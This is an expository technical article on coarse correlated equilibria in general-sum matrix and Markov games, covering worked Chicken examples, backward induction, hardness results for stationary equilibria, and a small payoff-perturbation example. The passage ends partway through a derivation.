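# Coarse correlated equilibria in general-sum Markov games and their instability under payoff changes

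## Matrix games and coarse correlated equilibrium

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties choose. An equilibrium, its central concept, is a plan of play that no party has reason to abandon. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is one of the most permissive kinds. It is a joint plan for all the players, possibly coordinated by a shared random draw, from which no player gains by committing in advance to a different strategy. CCEs have become a standard tool in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several agents learn by trial and error in a common environment, because a computer can find one quickly even when other equilibria are impractical to compute. However, when the players' interests partly agree, a tiny change in the payoffs of the game can change the equilibrium payoffs by a fixed amount. This is a problem because payoffs estimated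 from data always contain small errors. Both the fast computation and the sensitivity to payoff changes are already present in games with a single move.

### Payoff tables

A matrix game (or normal-form game) has a finite number of players, each with a finite set of actions. All players choose their actions simultaneously, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. We write a for a combination of actions, aᵢ for player i's action, a₋ᵢ for the other players' actions, and uᵢ(a) for player i's payoff. Each player wants to maximize their own payoff.

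In a zero-sum game the payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, uses linear programming to derive the classical results that in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium can be computed quickly and a player receives the same expected payoff in every equilibrium. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not add up to zero. The players may agree about some outcomes and disagree about others, and two equilibria of the same game may give a player very different expected payoffs.

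Chicken is a small general-sum game in which two drivers head for each other and each can yield or dare. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses a version with the following payoffs, where the row player's is listed first.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both drivers want to avoid the crash in the bottom right cell, but each would rather be the one who dares.

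### What each equilibrium rules out

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions. A joint distribution σ assigns a probability σ(a) to every cell of the table. If the players randomise independently, σ(a) is the product of their separate probabilities. Otherwise their actions are correlated, and the usual picture is a mediator who draws a cell from σ and privately recommends to each player their action in that cell.

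A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent mixed strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3.

Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Here the players know σ, each hears their own recommendation, and no player gains by disobeying it. For every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

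Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. In the 1987 paper Aumann gave the notion a foundation: if players share the same prior beliefs, and each picks the action with the highest expected payoff given what they know, then an outside observer will see a correlated equilibrium.

Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, weakened the requirement. In a CCE a player has to choose between the plan and a fixed action of their own before hearing any recommendation. A joint distribution σ is a CCE if, for every player i and every action aᵢ′,

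Σ σ(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ σ(a) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

with both sums running over all cells of the table. In words: the payoff player i expects from following the plan is at least the payoff player i would expect from always playing aᵢ′ while everybody else went on following it. If the inequality holds only after one subtracts η from the right-hand side, so that no player can gain more than η by such a commitment, σ is an η-approximate CCE. The condition is older than its name. James Hannan's work of 1957 on repeated play already contained it, which is why some economists call the set of CCEs the Hannan set.

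Each of these sets contains the one before. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so a recommendation gives a player no information about the others' actions. Every action the equilibrium uses is already a best reply to the others' strategies, so no player gains by disobeying, and the equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. For a fixed alternative aᵢ′, summing the correlated-equilibrium inequalities over all recommendations aᵢ gives the CCE inequality for aᵢ′, so every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so every finite game has a CCE too.

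### Checking the inequalities

Suppose the mediator in Chicken draws (Yield, Yield), (Yield, Dare) and (Dare, Yield) with probability 1/3 each and never draws the crash. The row player's side of the check needs three numbers:

| Row player's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Follow the plan | (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 |
| Always yield | 6 · 2/3 + 2 · 1/3 = 14/3 |
| Always dare | 7 · 2/3 + 0 · 1/3 = 14/3 |

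The weights are 2/3 and 1/3 because the column player yields in two of the three cells. Following the plan gives an expected payoff 1/3 higher than either commitment. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the column player, and the distribution is a CCE. It is also a correlated equilibrium. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, and expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 from daring instead of 6 from yielding. As Aumann pointed out, the players could not reach the payoff pair (5, 5) by randomizing among the three Nash equilibria.

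The drivers can do better than this. With probability 1/2 on (Yield, Yield) and 1/4 on each cell where only one driver dares, both expect 5.25. A driver who always dares instead also expects exactly 5.25, so the plan is only just a CCE. No CCE of this game has a higher total payoff. Chicken therefore has CCEs worth (5, 5), (5.25, 5.25), (7, 2) and (2, 7) to the two drivers, among many others. Choosing a single one requires a selection rule, such as "take the CCE with the highest total payoff".

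In Chicken, the CCEs are exactly the correlated equilibria, because each driver has only two actions. Committing to always dare differs from following the recommendations only when the recommendation is to yield, so the gain from committing is the gain from disobeying that recommendation, multiplied by its probability. The same reasoning applies to always yielding, so both concepts impose the same inequalities.

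A third action is enough to pull them apart. Lecture notes from the University of Bonn, *Algorithmic Game Theory*, give an example with actions A, B and C. On A and B the players have a game of matching pennies: one wins 1, the other loses 1, and the loser would have won by switching. If both play C, each loses 10. If only one of them plays C, both suffer an infinite loss. Now let the mediator draw (A, A) or (C, C) with probability 1/2 each. A player who commits in advance to any single action ends up, half the time, in a cell where only one player has chosen C, so nobody commits and the distribution is a CCE. But the player who loses at (A, A), on hearing "A", knows that the opponent is playing A too, and does better with B. The plan survives only because the players must decide before they hear anything. (The infinity is a convenience. A loss of 12 would do.)

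### Why algorithms look for a CCE

The CCE inequality is linear in the probabilities σ(a) because the payoffs are known constants. The CCEs are therefore exactly the solutions of a system of linear constraints, which also requires the probabilities to be non-negative and sum to one. For two players with m actions each, the system has m² unknowns and 2m incentive conditions. Linear programming solves it in time polynomial in the number of cells, a result that Roughgarden credits to Gilboa and Zemel. The same program can select a CCE that maximises any given linear objective, such as the players' total payoff, with little extra computation.

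The conditions for a Nash equilibrium are not all linear in σ, because they require σ to be a product of independent strategies. Any mixture of two CCEs is also a CCE, but a mixture of two Nash equilibria may not be a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, (Dare, Yield) and (Yield, Dare) are both Nash equilibria, but a fair coin toss between them is not, because no pair of independent strategies produces it.

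The theoretical evidence that Nash equilibria are hard to compute comes from a class of problems called PPAD. These problems can be described as searches in a directed graph that is far too large to write down. Every node has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, and a short program lists the neighbours of any node. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. A solution exists because the path must end somewhere, but the obvious method, walking along the path, may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with rational payoffs is PPAD-complete, and *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) still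 cites this as the standing result. The evidence is conditional because nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has found one either. Roughgarden explains that NP-completeness does not apply because a Nash equilibrium always exists and is easy to verify, which makes the search easier than an NP-complete problem under the usual assumptions.

*Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that has to solve a general-sum matrix game repeatedly, so it uses the CCE, which is the easiest of the three equilibria to compute. Any CCE of the matrix game is enough for the paper's proof.

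There is also a way to reach a CCE without writing down a linear program at all. Let the players repeat the game T times, and let a(t) be the combination they play in round t. Player i's average regret for an action aᵢ′ is the extra payoff per round that player i would have earned by playing aᵢ′ throughout, with the others' play unchanged. A no-regret learning rule is one that keeps the largest such regret, in the long run, at or below zero, whatever the others do. Let σ(a) be the fraction of rounds in which the players used combination a. Grouping the rounds by combination gives

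(1/T) Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(a(t))] = Σ σ(a) [uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)],

where the left-hand sum runs over rounds and the right-hand one over cells. On the left is player i's regret. On the right is player i's gain from committing to aᵢ′ when the plan is σ. If every player's regret is at most η, then σ is an η-approximate CCE, and that is the whole proof. The players never need a mediator, because their reactions to a shared history supply the correlation.

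The method is fast. Roughgarden considers smooth fictitious play, in which each player favours actions exponentially according to how well they would have done so far, and shows that with m actions per player about (log m)/η² rounds suffice. With better learning rules, whose total regret hardly grows over time, the error falls roughly as 1/T (*Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, 2022). As the number of players increases, the table and the linear program grow exponentially, while the learners' work grows only polynomially. The argument shows that average play approaches the set of CCEs, but it does not guarantee that play settles on any particular CCE.

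### Plans made of bad actions

The standard objection to the CCE is that it admits too much. An action is strictly dominated if some other action pays its player more whatever the others do, and no sensible player would choose it. Yet Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, showed that a CCE can consist of nothing else. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, give a version with numbers:

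| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 2/3 | 0, 0 | 0, −1/3 |
| **B** | 2/3, 1 | 2/3, 2/3 | −1/3, 0 | −1/3, −1/3 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, −1/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 2/3 |
| **D** | −1/3, 0 | −1/3, −1/3 | 2/3, 1 | 2/3, 2/3 |

Both players want their actions to fall in the same pair, {A, B} or {C, D}. B and D are copies of A and C, respectively, with a penalty of 1/3, so they are strictly dominated. Suppose the mediator draws (B, B) or (D, D) with probability 1/2 each. Following the plan gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3. Committing in advance to A or C avoids the penalty but gives only 1/2, because the other player's action is in the same pair only half the time. Committing to B or D gives 1/6. Every CCE inequality therefore holds with a slack of at least 1/6. The plan is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play B gains 1/3 by switching to A.

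So a CCE is a poor forecast of how reasonable people would behave, and knowing that learners approach the set of CCEs tells us less about their behaviour than it seems to. The usual reply is that actual learning rules do better than the definition requires. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk themselves proved, for two players, that a large class of no-regret rules abandons strictly dominated actions. These rules pick only actions with positive regret. Once the largest regret is tiny, any such action is nearly a best reply to the opponent's average play, whereas a strictly dominated action falls short of a best reply by a fixed margin. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) has a related result for two "mean-based" learners, which almost never play an action whose average past payoff is clearly lower than another's. If their play converges, it converges to a CCE in which no action is even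 weakly dominated against the actions the opponent uses.

That reply does not help someone who computes a CCE with a linear program, whose constraints allow the plan above. They can exclude it by deleting strictly dominated actions before solving. A CCE of the smaller table is still a CCE of the full one, because committing to a deleted action gives a lower payoff than committing to whatever dominates it. The permissiveness of CCE can also benefit the players. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2014) describes a class of two-person games, including a standard model of two competing firms, in which some CCE gives the players higher payoffs than Nash equilibrium does, while no correlated equilibrium can. On balance, the objection is serious for anyone who treats the CCE as a prediction, but much less so for an algorithm designer, who needs only the inequalities.

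### Small changes in the payoffs

An algorithm that learns a game from data works with a payoff table that is slightly wrong. A payoff perturbation of size δ changes each entry of every player's payoff table by at most δ. A quantity computed from the table is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that every perturbation of size δ changes the quantity by at most Lδ. For example, a player's expected payoff under a fixed joint distribution σ is Lipschitz with L = 1, because it is an average of table entries. This argument does not apply when σ is itself computed from the perturbed table, and Xie and colleagues noted that the CCEs of a general-sum game are not Lipschitz in the payoffs.

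## Coarse correlated equilibria in Markov games and how to compute them

A matrix game ends after one move. In most multi-agent reinforcement learning problems, an action also changes the situation in which the players choose next, so its full payoff includes whatever follows. The players are not given a table of these payoffs and have to work it out from the later steps of the game. Its entries depend on how they plan to play those steps.

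### States, steps and values

Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games, also known as stochastic games, in 1953. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) defines a version with n players and H steps. At each step h, the game is in one of finitely many states s. The players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. If their joint action is a, player i receives a reward rᵢ(h, s, a), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | h, s, a). Play starts in a fixed state s₁, and each player wants to maximise their own expected total reward. The game is called "Markov" because rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current step, state and actions.

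As a small example, suppose the two drivers from Chicken meet twice. In the state Road, they play Chicken with the same payoffs as before. If they crash at the first meeting, the game moves to the state Wreck, where both get 0 whatever they do. Otherwise, the game stays in Road and they play Chicken again.

A joint Markov policy π assigns to every step and state a joint distribution π(a | h, s) over the players' actions. A mediator draws a new combination from it at every step. Write Vᵢ(h, s) for the total reward that player i expects from step h onward, starting in state s, if everybody follows π. The Q-value Qᵢ(h, s, a) is the same expectation when the players first take the combination a and follow π afterwards. Set Vᵢ(H+1, s) = 0, because nothing happens after the last step. Then

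Qᵢ(h, s, a) = rᵢ(h, s, a) + Σ P(s′ | h, s, a) Vᵢ(h+1, s′),

Vᵢ(h, s) = Σ π(a | h, s) Qᵢ(h, s, a),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over combinations of actions. For a given step and state, the Q-values of all players fill an ordinary payoff table. The matrix game with this table is the stage game at that step and state.

### Leaving the plan

If player i rejects the plan in a Markov game, they commit to a whole policy rather than to a single action, as they would in a matrix game. They still see the state at every step and can react to it, but they no longer hear the mediator's recommendations. The other players keep following their part of the plan, π₋ᵢ, which is the distribution of their actions under π, averaged over the mediator's recommendations to player i.

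Against a fixed π₋ᵢ, player i faces a Markov decision process, the single-player counterpart of a Markov game. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, recall a useful consequence: player i always has a best response that ignores the history and involves no randomisation. Its value Bᵢ(h, s) satisfies

Bᵢ(h, s) = max Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h, s) [rᵢ(h, s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)) + Σ P(s′ | h, s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)) Bᵢ(h+1, s′)],

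with the maximum over player i's actions aᵢ′, and Bᵢ(H+1, s) = 0.

The policy π is a CCE of the Markov game if Bᵢ(1, s₁) ≤ Vᵢ(1, s₁) for every player i. The equilibrium gap of π is the largest difference Bᵢ(1, s₁) − Vᵢ(1, s₁) over the players, and π is an η-approximate CCE if the gap is at most η. The gap can be negative because a player who leaves the plan loses the benefit of correlated draws, so even their best policy may earn less than following the plan.

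This definition compares values only at the start of the game. A stricter version, the perfect CCE, requires the same inequality from every state and, in finite-horizon games, at every step. The difference affects both what players can achieve and what theorists can prove.

### Backward induction

When the game is fully known, backward induction finds a CCE. At the last step, H, the Q-values are just the rewards because nothing follows. For each state s, the algorithm uses linear programming to find a CCE of the stage game and records each player's expected payoff as Vᵢ(H, s). These values, together with the rewards and transition probabilities, give the Q-values at step H−1. The algorithm repeats this process back to step 1. The stage-game CCEs together form a joint Markov policy that is a CCE of the whole game.

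In the two-meeting game, suppose the drivers use the plan that gives probability 1/3 to each cell except the crash. At the second meeting this is a CCE worth 5 to each driver, while the Wreck is worth 0. Adding these values to the rewards of the first meeting gives the following stage game:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 11, 11 | 7, 12 |
| **Dare** | 12, 7 | 0, 0 |

The same plan is also a CCE of the stage game at the first meeting. Following it gives a driver (11 + 7 + 12)/3 = 10, while always yielding gives 11 · 2/3 + 7 · 1/3 = 29/3 and always daring gives 12 · 2/3 = 8. Each driver's value for the whole game is therefore 10.

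In a single round, a symmetric plan that never recommends a crash can recommend (Yield, Yield) at most half the time. At the first of two meetings, the limit rises to 7/9 because a driver who crashes now also loses the second meeting. If the plan puts probability 7/9 on (Yield, Yield) and 1/9 on each cell where one driver dares, each driver's expected payoff is 32/3.

The choice of CCE at the last step also changes the earlier stage games. Suppose the mediator always picks (Dare, Yield) at the second meeting, so that the Road is worth 7 to the row player and 2 to the column player. The four cells of the first stage game become (13, 8), (9, 9), (14, 4) and (0, 0). The equal-thirds plan is still a CCE of that table, but the values of the whole game are now 12 and 7 instead of 10 and 10. Backward induction therefore needs a selection rule at every stage game, and two people who apply different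 rules to the same game may get very different answers.

### Why solving each stage is enough

A CCE of each stage game rules out any gain from deviating at that step and then returning to the plan. A CCE of the Markov game must also rule out any gain from deviating for good, and a short induction shows that the stage-game conditions guarantee this.

Suppose that π(· | h, s) is a CCE of the stage game at every step and state. The claim is that Bᵢ(h, s) ≤ Vᵢ(h, s) everywhere. After the last step both sides are zero. Suppose that the claim holds at step h+1. Replacing Bᵢ(h+1, s′) by Vᵢ(h+1, s′) in the formula for the best response can then only increase the right-hand side, because probabilities are not negative. The expression in square brackets becomes a Q-value, so

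Bᵢ(h, s) ≤ max Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h, s) Qᵢ(h, s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)) ≤ Vᵢ(h, s).

The second inequality is the CCE condition of the stage game. The claim therefore holds at step h and, by backward induction, at step 1, so π is a CCE of the Markov game. Every finite matrix game has a CCE, so the argument also proves that every finite Markov game with a finite horizon has a CCE that is a Markov policy.

This holds in the example. A driver's best policy against the equal-thirds plan is to yield at the first meeting and take either action at the second, for a total of 14/3 + 14/3 = 28/3. Yielding was worth 29/3 in the first stage game because the driver was assumed to return to the plan, worth 5, at the second meeting. Both totals are below the 10 that the driver gets by following the plan throughout.

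If the solver is inexact and leaves a possible gain of up to ηₕ in the stage games of step h, the same induction gives a gap of at most η₁ + … + η_H. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, prove the corresponding bound for Nash equilibria. (Errors in the Q-values themselves are a separate problem, because they can also change which equilibrium the solver picks.)

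The induction bounds the value of a best response from every state and step, which is more than the definition requires, so backward induction produces a perfect CCE. The bound also covers a player who follows the plan in some states and deviates in others, because each deviation is unprofitable given what follows, and so no combination of them can help.

Conversely, a CCE of the whole game need not consist of CCEs of its stage games. For example, a policy can keep the equal-thirds plan at the first meeting, but at the second give probability 3/5 to (Yield, Yield) and 1/5 to each cell where exactly one driver dares. At the second meeting, following the plan gives 5.4 and always daring gives 5.6, so the plan is not a CCE of that stage game. The whole policy is still a CCE. It is worth 5 + 5.4 = 10.4, while a driver who abandons it from the start gets at most 14/3 + 5.6, or about 10.27, because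 the loss at the first meeting outweighs the gain at the second. This depends on the definition, which makes players decide before the first meeting whether to follow the policy. A driver who could follow it once and then leave would get 10.6.

The ordinary CCE is therefore a weaker guarantee in a long game than in a short one. If players can reconsider during the game, a perfect CCE is a more sensible target, and finding one takes no extra computation when the game is known and has a finite horizon.

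### Policies that remember

A Markov policy consists of one joint distribution for each step and state, so it is easy to store. Song and colleagues define the CCE for the much larger class of general correlated policies, in which the distribution at step h may depend on all earlier states and actions and on a random seed that the players share. The equilibrium condition is the same, except that the deviating player may also use the history.

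If the drivers remember their first meeting, they can punish a deviation at the second. Suppose the policy is for both to yield at the first meeting. If both do, they use the equal-thirds plan at the second. If one dares instead, the other dares at the second meeting, and the offender can do no better than yield. Following this policy gives each driver 6 + 5 = 11. Daring at the first meeting gives at most 7 + 2 = 9, and deviating only at the second gives 6 + 14/3 ≈ 10.7, so the policy is a CCE.

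No Markov CCE can have both drivers yield for certain at the first meeting. The state is Road whether a driver dared or both yielded, so a Markov policy must prescribe the same play at the second meeting in either case. A driver who dares at the first meeting gains 1. In any plan for a single round of Chicken, at least one driver loses no more than 1/2 by committing to an action, so at least one driver can dare at the first meeting and still come out ahead after the second.

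A shared seed can coordinate behaviour over time without punishment. The drivers might toss a coin before the game to decide who dares at the first meeting, and let the other dare at the second. Each then gets exactly 9. A Markov policy would toss a new coin at each meeting, and half the time the same driver would dare twice.

A policy that depends on history may be awkward to write down. If the drivers met ten times without any crash ending the game, a table of the policy could need 4⁹ = 262,144 entries for the tenth meeting, one for each history of actions. A seed can replace much of that table, and several algorithms that learn a CCE from play return policies of this kind. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that players need shared randomness to carry out a correlated policy, whether or not it is Markov.

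### The size of the stage game

Backward induction solves one matrix game for each step and state. This takes little computation with two players, but the games grow quickly as players are added, because each payoff table has as many cells as the product of the players' action counts. With ten players and five actions each, the table has 5¹⁰ cells, or almost ten million, and each cell holds ten payoffs. The linear program has only 50 incentive conditions, but it has one unknown for every cell.

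Backward induction takes time polynomial in the number of cells in the joint table, not in the number of players. Estimating the game from data is harder still, because a method that estimates every Q-value separately has to try every combination of actions. Song and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that never builds the joint table. The amount of data it needs grows with the largest number of actions any one player has.

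Many large games have a short description, for instance because each player's payoff depends on only a few other players. Finding a CCE in such games can be easy even when finding a good one is hard. Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett proved in 2015 that for these games it can be NP-hard to find any CCE with a higher total payoff than the worst one. Selecting the CCE with the highest total payoff takes little computation when a program can list the whole payoff table, but it may be infeasible when the table is too large to list.

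### Games without a last step

Many Markov games have no natural end. The usual model for these games uses the same reward and transition functions at every step and weights the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ keeps values on the same scale as the rewards.

Backward induction still works approximately here. The steps after step H have a total weight of γᴴ, so if rewards are between 0 and 1, the players can solve the first H steps by backward induction and play anything afterwards, and nobody can gain more than γᴴ by deviating. Getting this bound below 0.01 takes 7 steps for γ = 1/2 and 459 for γ = 0.99.

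The resulting policy can depend on the time step, so it may prescribe one thing in a state at step 3 and another in the same state at step 4. This dependence seems unnecessary when the game never changes. A stationary policy instead uses the same joint distribution whenever the game returns to a state. A single-player problem always has an optimal stationary policy, and algorithms can find one quickly. For games, Fink and Takahashi proved in the 1960s that stationary Nash equilibria exist, so stationary CCEs exist too.

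In single-player problems and two-player zero-sum games, running backward induction for enough steps makes the values settle down, because each step shrinks the difference between any two starting guesses. In general, though, this method does not reliably find an equilibrium whose plans stop changing. Park and colleagues explain that a stage game may have several equilibrium values, and nothing forces the solver to pick matching ones from step to step.

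Backward induction can fail to find a stationary Nash equilibrium even when the solver has no choices to make. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) recalls a two-player game by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each player controls one state and has two actions there. The game's only stationary Nash equilibrium is mixed, but backward induction has the controlling player choose the better action, so it never produces a mixture unless the actions tie. Zinkevich and colleagues proposed accepting equilibria that cycle.

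### Why stationary equilibria are hard to compute

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the difficulty is inherent to the problem. For some constant η > 0, computing an η-approximate perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game. This holds even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2, and turn-based play, where only one player has a choice in each state.

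In a turn-based game, only one player's action matters in each state. If the mediator also draws anew at every visit, there is nothing to correlate, so every stationary CCE amounts to a stationary Nash equilibrium. CCEs therefore lose their advantage over Nash equilibria in these games, and to prove that stationary CCEs are hard to find, it is enough to prove that stationary Nash equilibria are.

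The proof starts from a generalised circuit, a network of arithmetic gates whose wires may form loops. The task is to give every node a number between 0 and 1 such that each gate's output is approximately correct. One kind of gate outputs a constant, another outputs a weighted sum of two inputs, cut off at 0 and 1, and a third compares two inputs. Because of the loops, we can't evaluate the gates in order and must find numbers that satisfy all of them at once. Aviad Rubinstein proved that this problem is PPAD-complete even if each gate may be wrong by a small constant.

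Daskalakis and colleagues translate each node v into a state where one player chooses between actions 0 and 1. The probability of action 1 represents the node's number. Suppose a gate must copy the number x from an input node to v. The construction adds a helper state w, where another player can move to v or to the input node and receives more reward for moving to the one where action 1 is more likely. At v, action 0 leads to w, and action 1 leads to a state where no player receives any further reward. The controller of v receives a bonus at w if the other player moves to v and a penalty if that player moves to the input node.

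Suppose the probability of action 1 at v is clearly above x. The controller of w then moves to v, so a visit to w brings a bonus. The controller of v should therefore always choose action 0, which contradicts the high probability of action 1. If the probability is clearly below x, the controller of w moves to the input, a visit to w brings a penalty, and the controller of v should always choose action 1, which is again a contradiction. So in equilibrium the probability must be close to x. Linking such gadgets in the same pattern as the gates gives a game whose approximate equilibria solve the circuit.

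This would nearly complete the proof if every state had its own player. With only two players, however, neighbouring gadgets may require different rewards for the same player in the same state. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore first rewrite the circuit as an equivalent one in which these conflicts cannot arise.

The theorem is weaker for the ordinary CCE, which compares values only at the start, because a constant gap averaged over the starting states allows a constant fraction of the gadgets to fail. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore prove hardness outright only for an accuracy that shrinks in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of states. For constant accuracy, they rely on the unproved "PCP for PPAD" conjecture that satisfying all but a small constant fraction of a circuit's gates is PPAD-hard.

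The constant in the perfect case is also small. Hansen and Nie simplified the proof and showed that the problem is PPAD-hard for every accuracy below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, with rewards between 0 and 1. They also showed that finding an exact stationary Nash equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game belongs to PPAD, so the problem is PPAD-complete. These results make it unlikely that anyone will find a method that works at every accuracy, as linear programming does for matrix games, but they do not rule out a fast algorithm for a stationary CCE that is accurate to, say, one percent of the reward range.

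### When correlation survives

One objection to the turn-based proof is that it shows stationary Nash equilibria are hard to compute only in games where they coincide with stationary CCEs. Stationary CCEs may still be easy to compute in games where players can correlate their actions.

In July 2026, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues answered this in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* with single-controller games, where both players affect the rewards but only one of them, always the same one, affects the transitions. They proved that computing an approximate perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-complete in these games too, with two players, two actions each and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16. For a discount factor of 1/16, their proof covers every accuracy below 1/65,536. Their result for the ordinary CCE requires either an accuracy of order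 1/S² or a version of the same conjecture.

Their construction also encodes a circuit, whose nodes now take the values 0, 1 or "undecided". Every node has a state in which the second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action. The controller earns 1 when the second player chooses action 1, so its own action affects its payoff only through the state that follows. In a NOT gate, the controller's action 0 at the output state leads to the input state, and action 1 leads to a final state worth 1/2. If the second player chooses action 1 at the input state at most a quarter of the time, that state is worth at most 19/64 to the controller. The controller therefore prefers the final state and almost always chooses action 1 at the output. The second player, who wants to match, mostly does the same, so an input of 0 produces an output of 1. If the second player chooses action 1 at the input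 at least three quarters of the time, the input state is worth at least 45/64, so the controller prefers it to the final state and the output is 0.

Farina and colleagues then give a CCE of such a game that depends on correlation. In one state the mediator draws (0, 0) with probability 4/5 and (1, 1) with probability 1/5, so the players always match. If they kept the same individual probabilities but drew independently, they would match only 17/25 of the time, and the second player would do better by always choosing 0, so the independent version is not a Nash equilibrium. This refutes the objection by showing that the problem stays hard even when the CCE is a real relaxation of Nash equilibrium.

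The difficulty of computing a CCE depends on the exact form of the policy. No-regret learning efficiently finds a CCE of a single-controller game if the players may draw a seed once, before the game, and use it to select a stationary policy for each of them. The seed correlates the players' actions across states and across visits, which a stationary Markov policy cannot do. The problem also becomes easy if the controller does not influence rewards, because the other players can then solve each state separately and the controller faces a single-player problem.

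### Zero-sum games on a network

Two-player zero-sum games are the classic case in which equilibria are well behaved, which raises the question of whether a zero-sum condition also helps with more players. Park and colleagues study games on a network. In each state, a player's reward is the sum of the rewards from separate two-player games with their neighbours, and all players' rewards add up to zero. Park and colleagues also restrict the transitions so that each player's Q-values are sums over neighbours too.

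In the one-move version of these games, a CCE gives a Nash equilibrium if each player draws independently from their own marginal distribution. Park and colleagues extend this to Markov games. If no player can gain more than η by deviating from a joint Markov policy, starting from any state, then in a game with H steps no player can gain more than (n+1)Hη when the players draw independently. Kalogiannis and Panageas, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, prove a similar result for networks that may change from state to state, provided that a single player controls the transitions in each state. They also show that independent draws may not give a Nash equilibrium when two players share that control.

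Stationary equilibria are still hard to compute. Park and colleagues prove that finding an approximate perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-hard if the network contains a triangle or a chain of four players. For the triangle, they take a hard two-player turn-based game and add a third player who has no choices and whose rewards offset the sum of the other two players' rewards. This makes the game zero-sum without changing the decisions the first two players face, so the zero-sum condition doesn't make the problem easier.

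The only connected networks without a triangle or a chain of four players are stars, in which one central player interacts with every other player. When the central player also controls the transitions, each backward step again shrinks differences in the values. Park and colleagues show that fictitious play, in which players respond to each other's past behaviour, then converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium, as long as play keeps returning to every state. For the other networks, they use nonstationary policies, which can depend on the time step. They compute these by backward induction, solving each stage game for a Nash equilibrium, which gives an approximate Nash equilibrium of the whole game in polynomial time.

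## A tiny payoff change that moves the equilibrium value by more than one

The equilibrium value of a matrix game is the list of expected payoffs, one per player, when everybody follows the equilibrium. The proof by Xie and colleagues that this value is not Lipschitz for CCEs of general-sum games rests on a pair of games with two players and two actions each, small enough to check by hand. (In the original, the second player tries to minimise. Here both players maximise, which only flips the sign of the second player's payoffs.)

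### The giving game

Two players each decide whether to give or to keep. Giving adds 1 to the other player's payoff and costs the giver c. If c is negative, the giver receives a small bonus instead. Keeping has no effect on anyone. With c = 0.01, the payoffs are:

| | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 0.99, 0.99 | −0.01, 1 |
| **Keep** | 1, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

With c = −0.01, they are:

| | Give | Keep |
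|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 1.01, 1.01 | 0.01, 1 |
| **Keep** | 1, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

No entry differs by more than 0.02 between the two tables. Yet only the game with the cost is a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by keeping, although both would be better off if both gave.

To find the CCEs, take any joint distribution σ and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 give. Player 1 receives 1 whenever player 2 gives and pays c whenever player 1 gives, so player 1 expects p₂ − c·p₁, however the two actions are correlated. Committing in advance to keep would bring p₂, and committing to give would bring p₂ − c. The CCE inequalities for player 1 are therefore

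p₂ − c·p₁ ≥ p₂, which simplifies to c·p₁ ≤ 0, and

p₂ − c·p₁ ≥ p₂ − c, which simplifies to c·(1 − p₁) ≥ 0.

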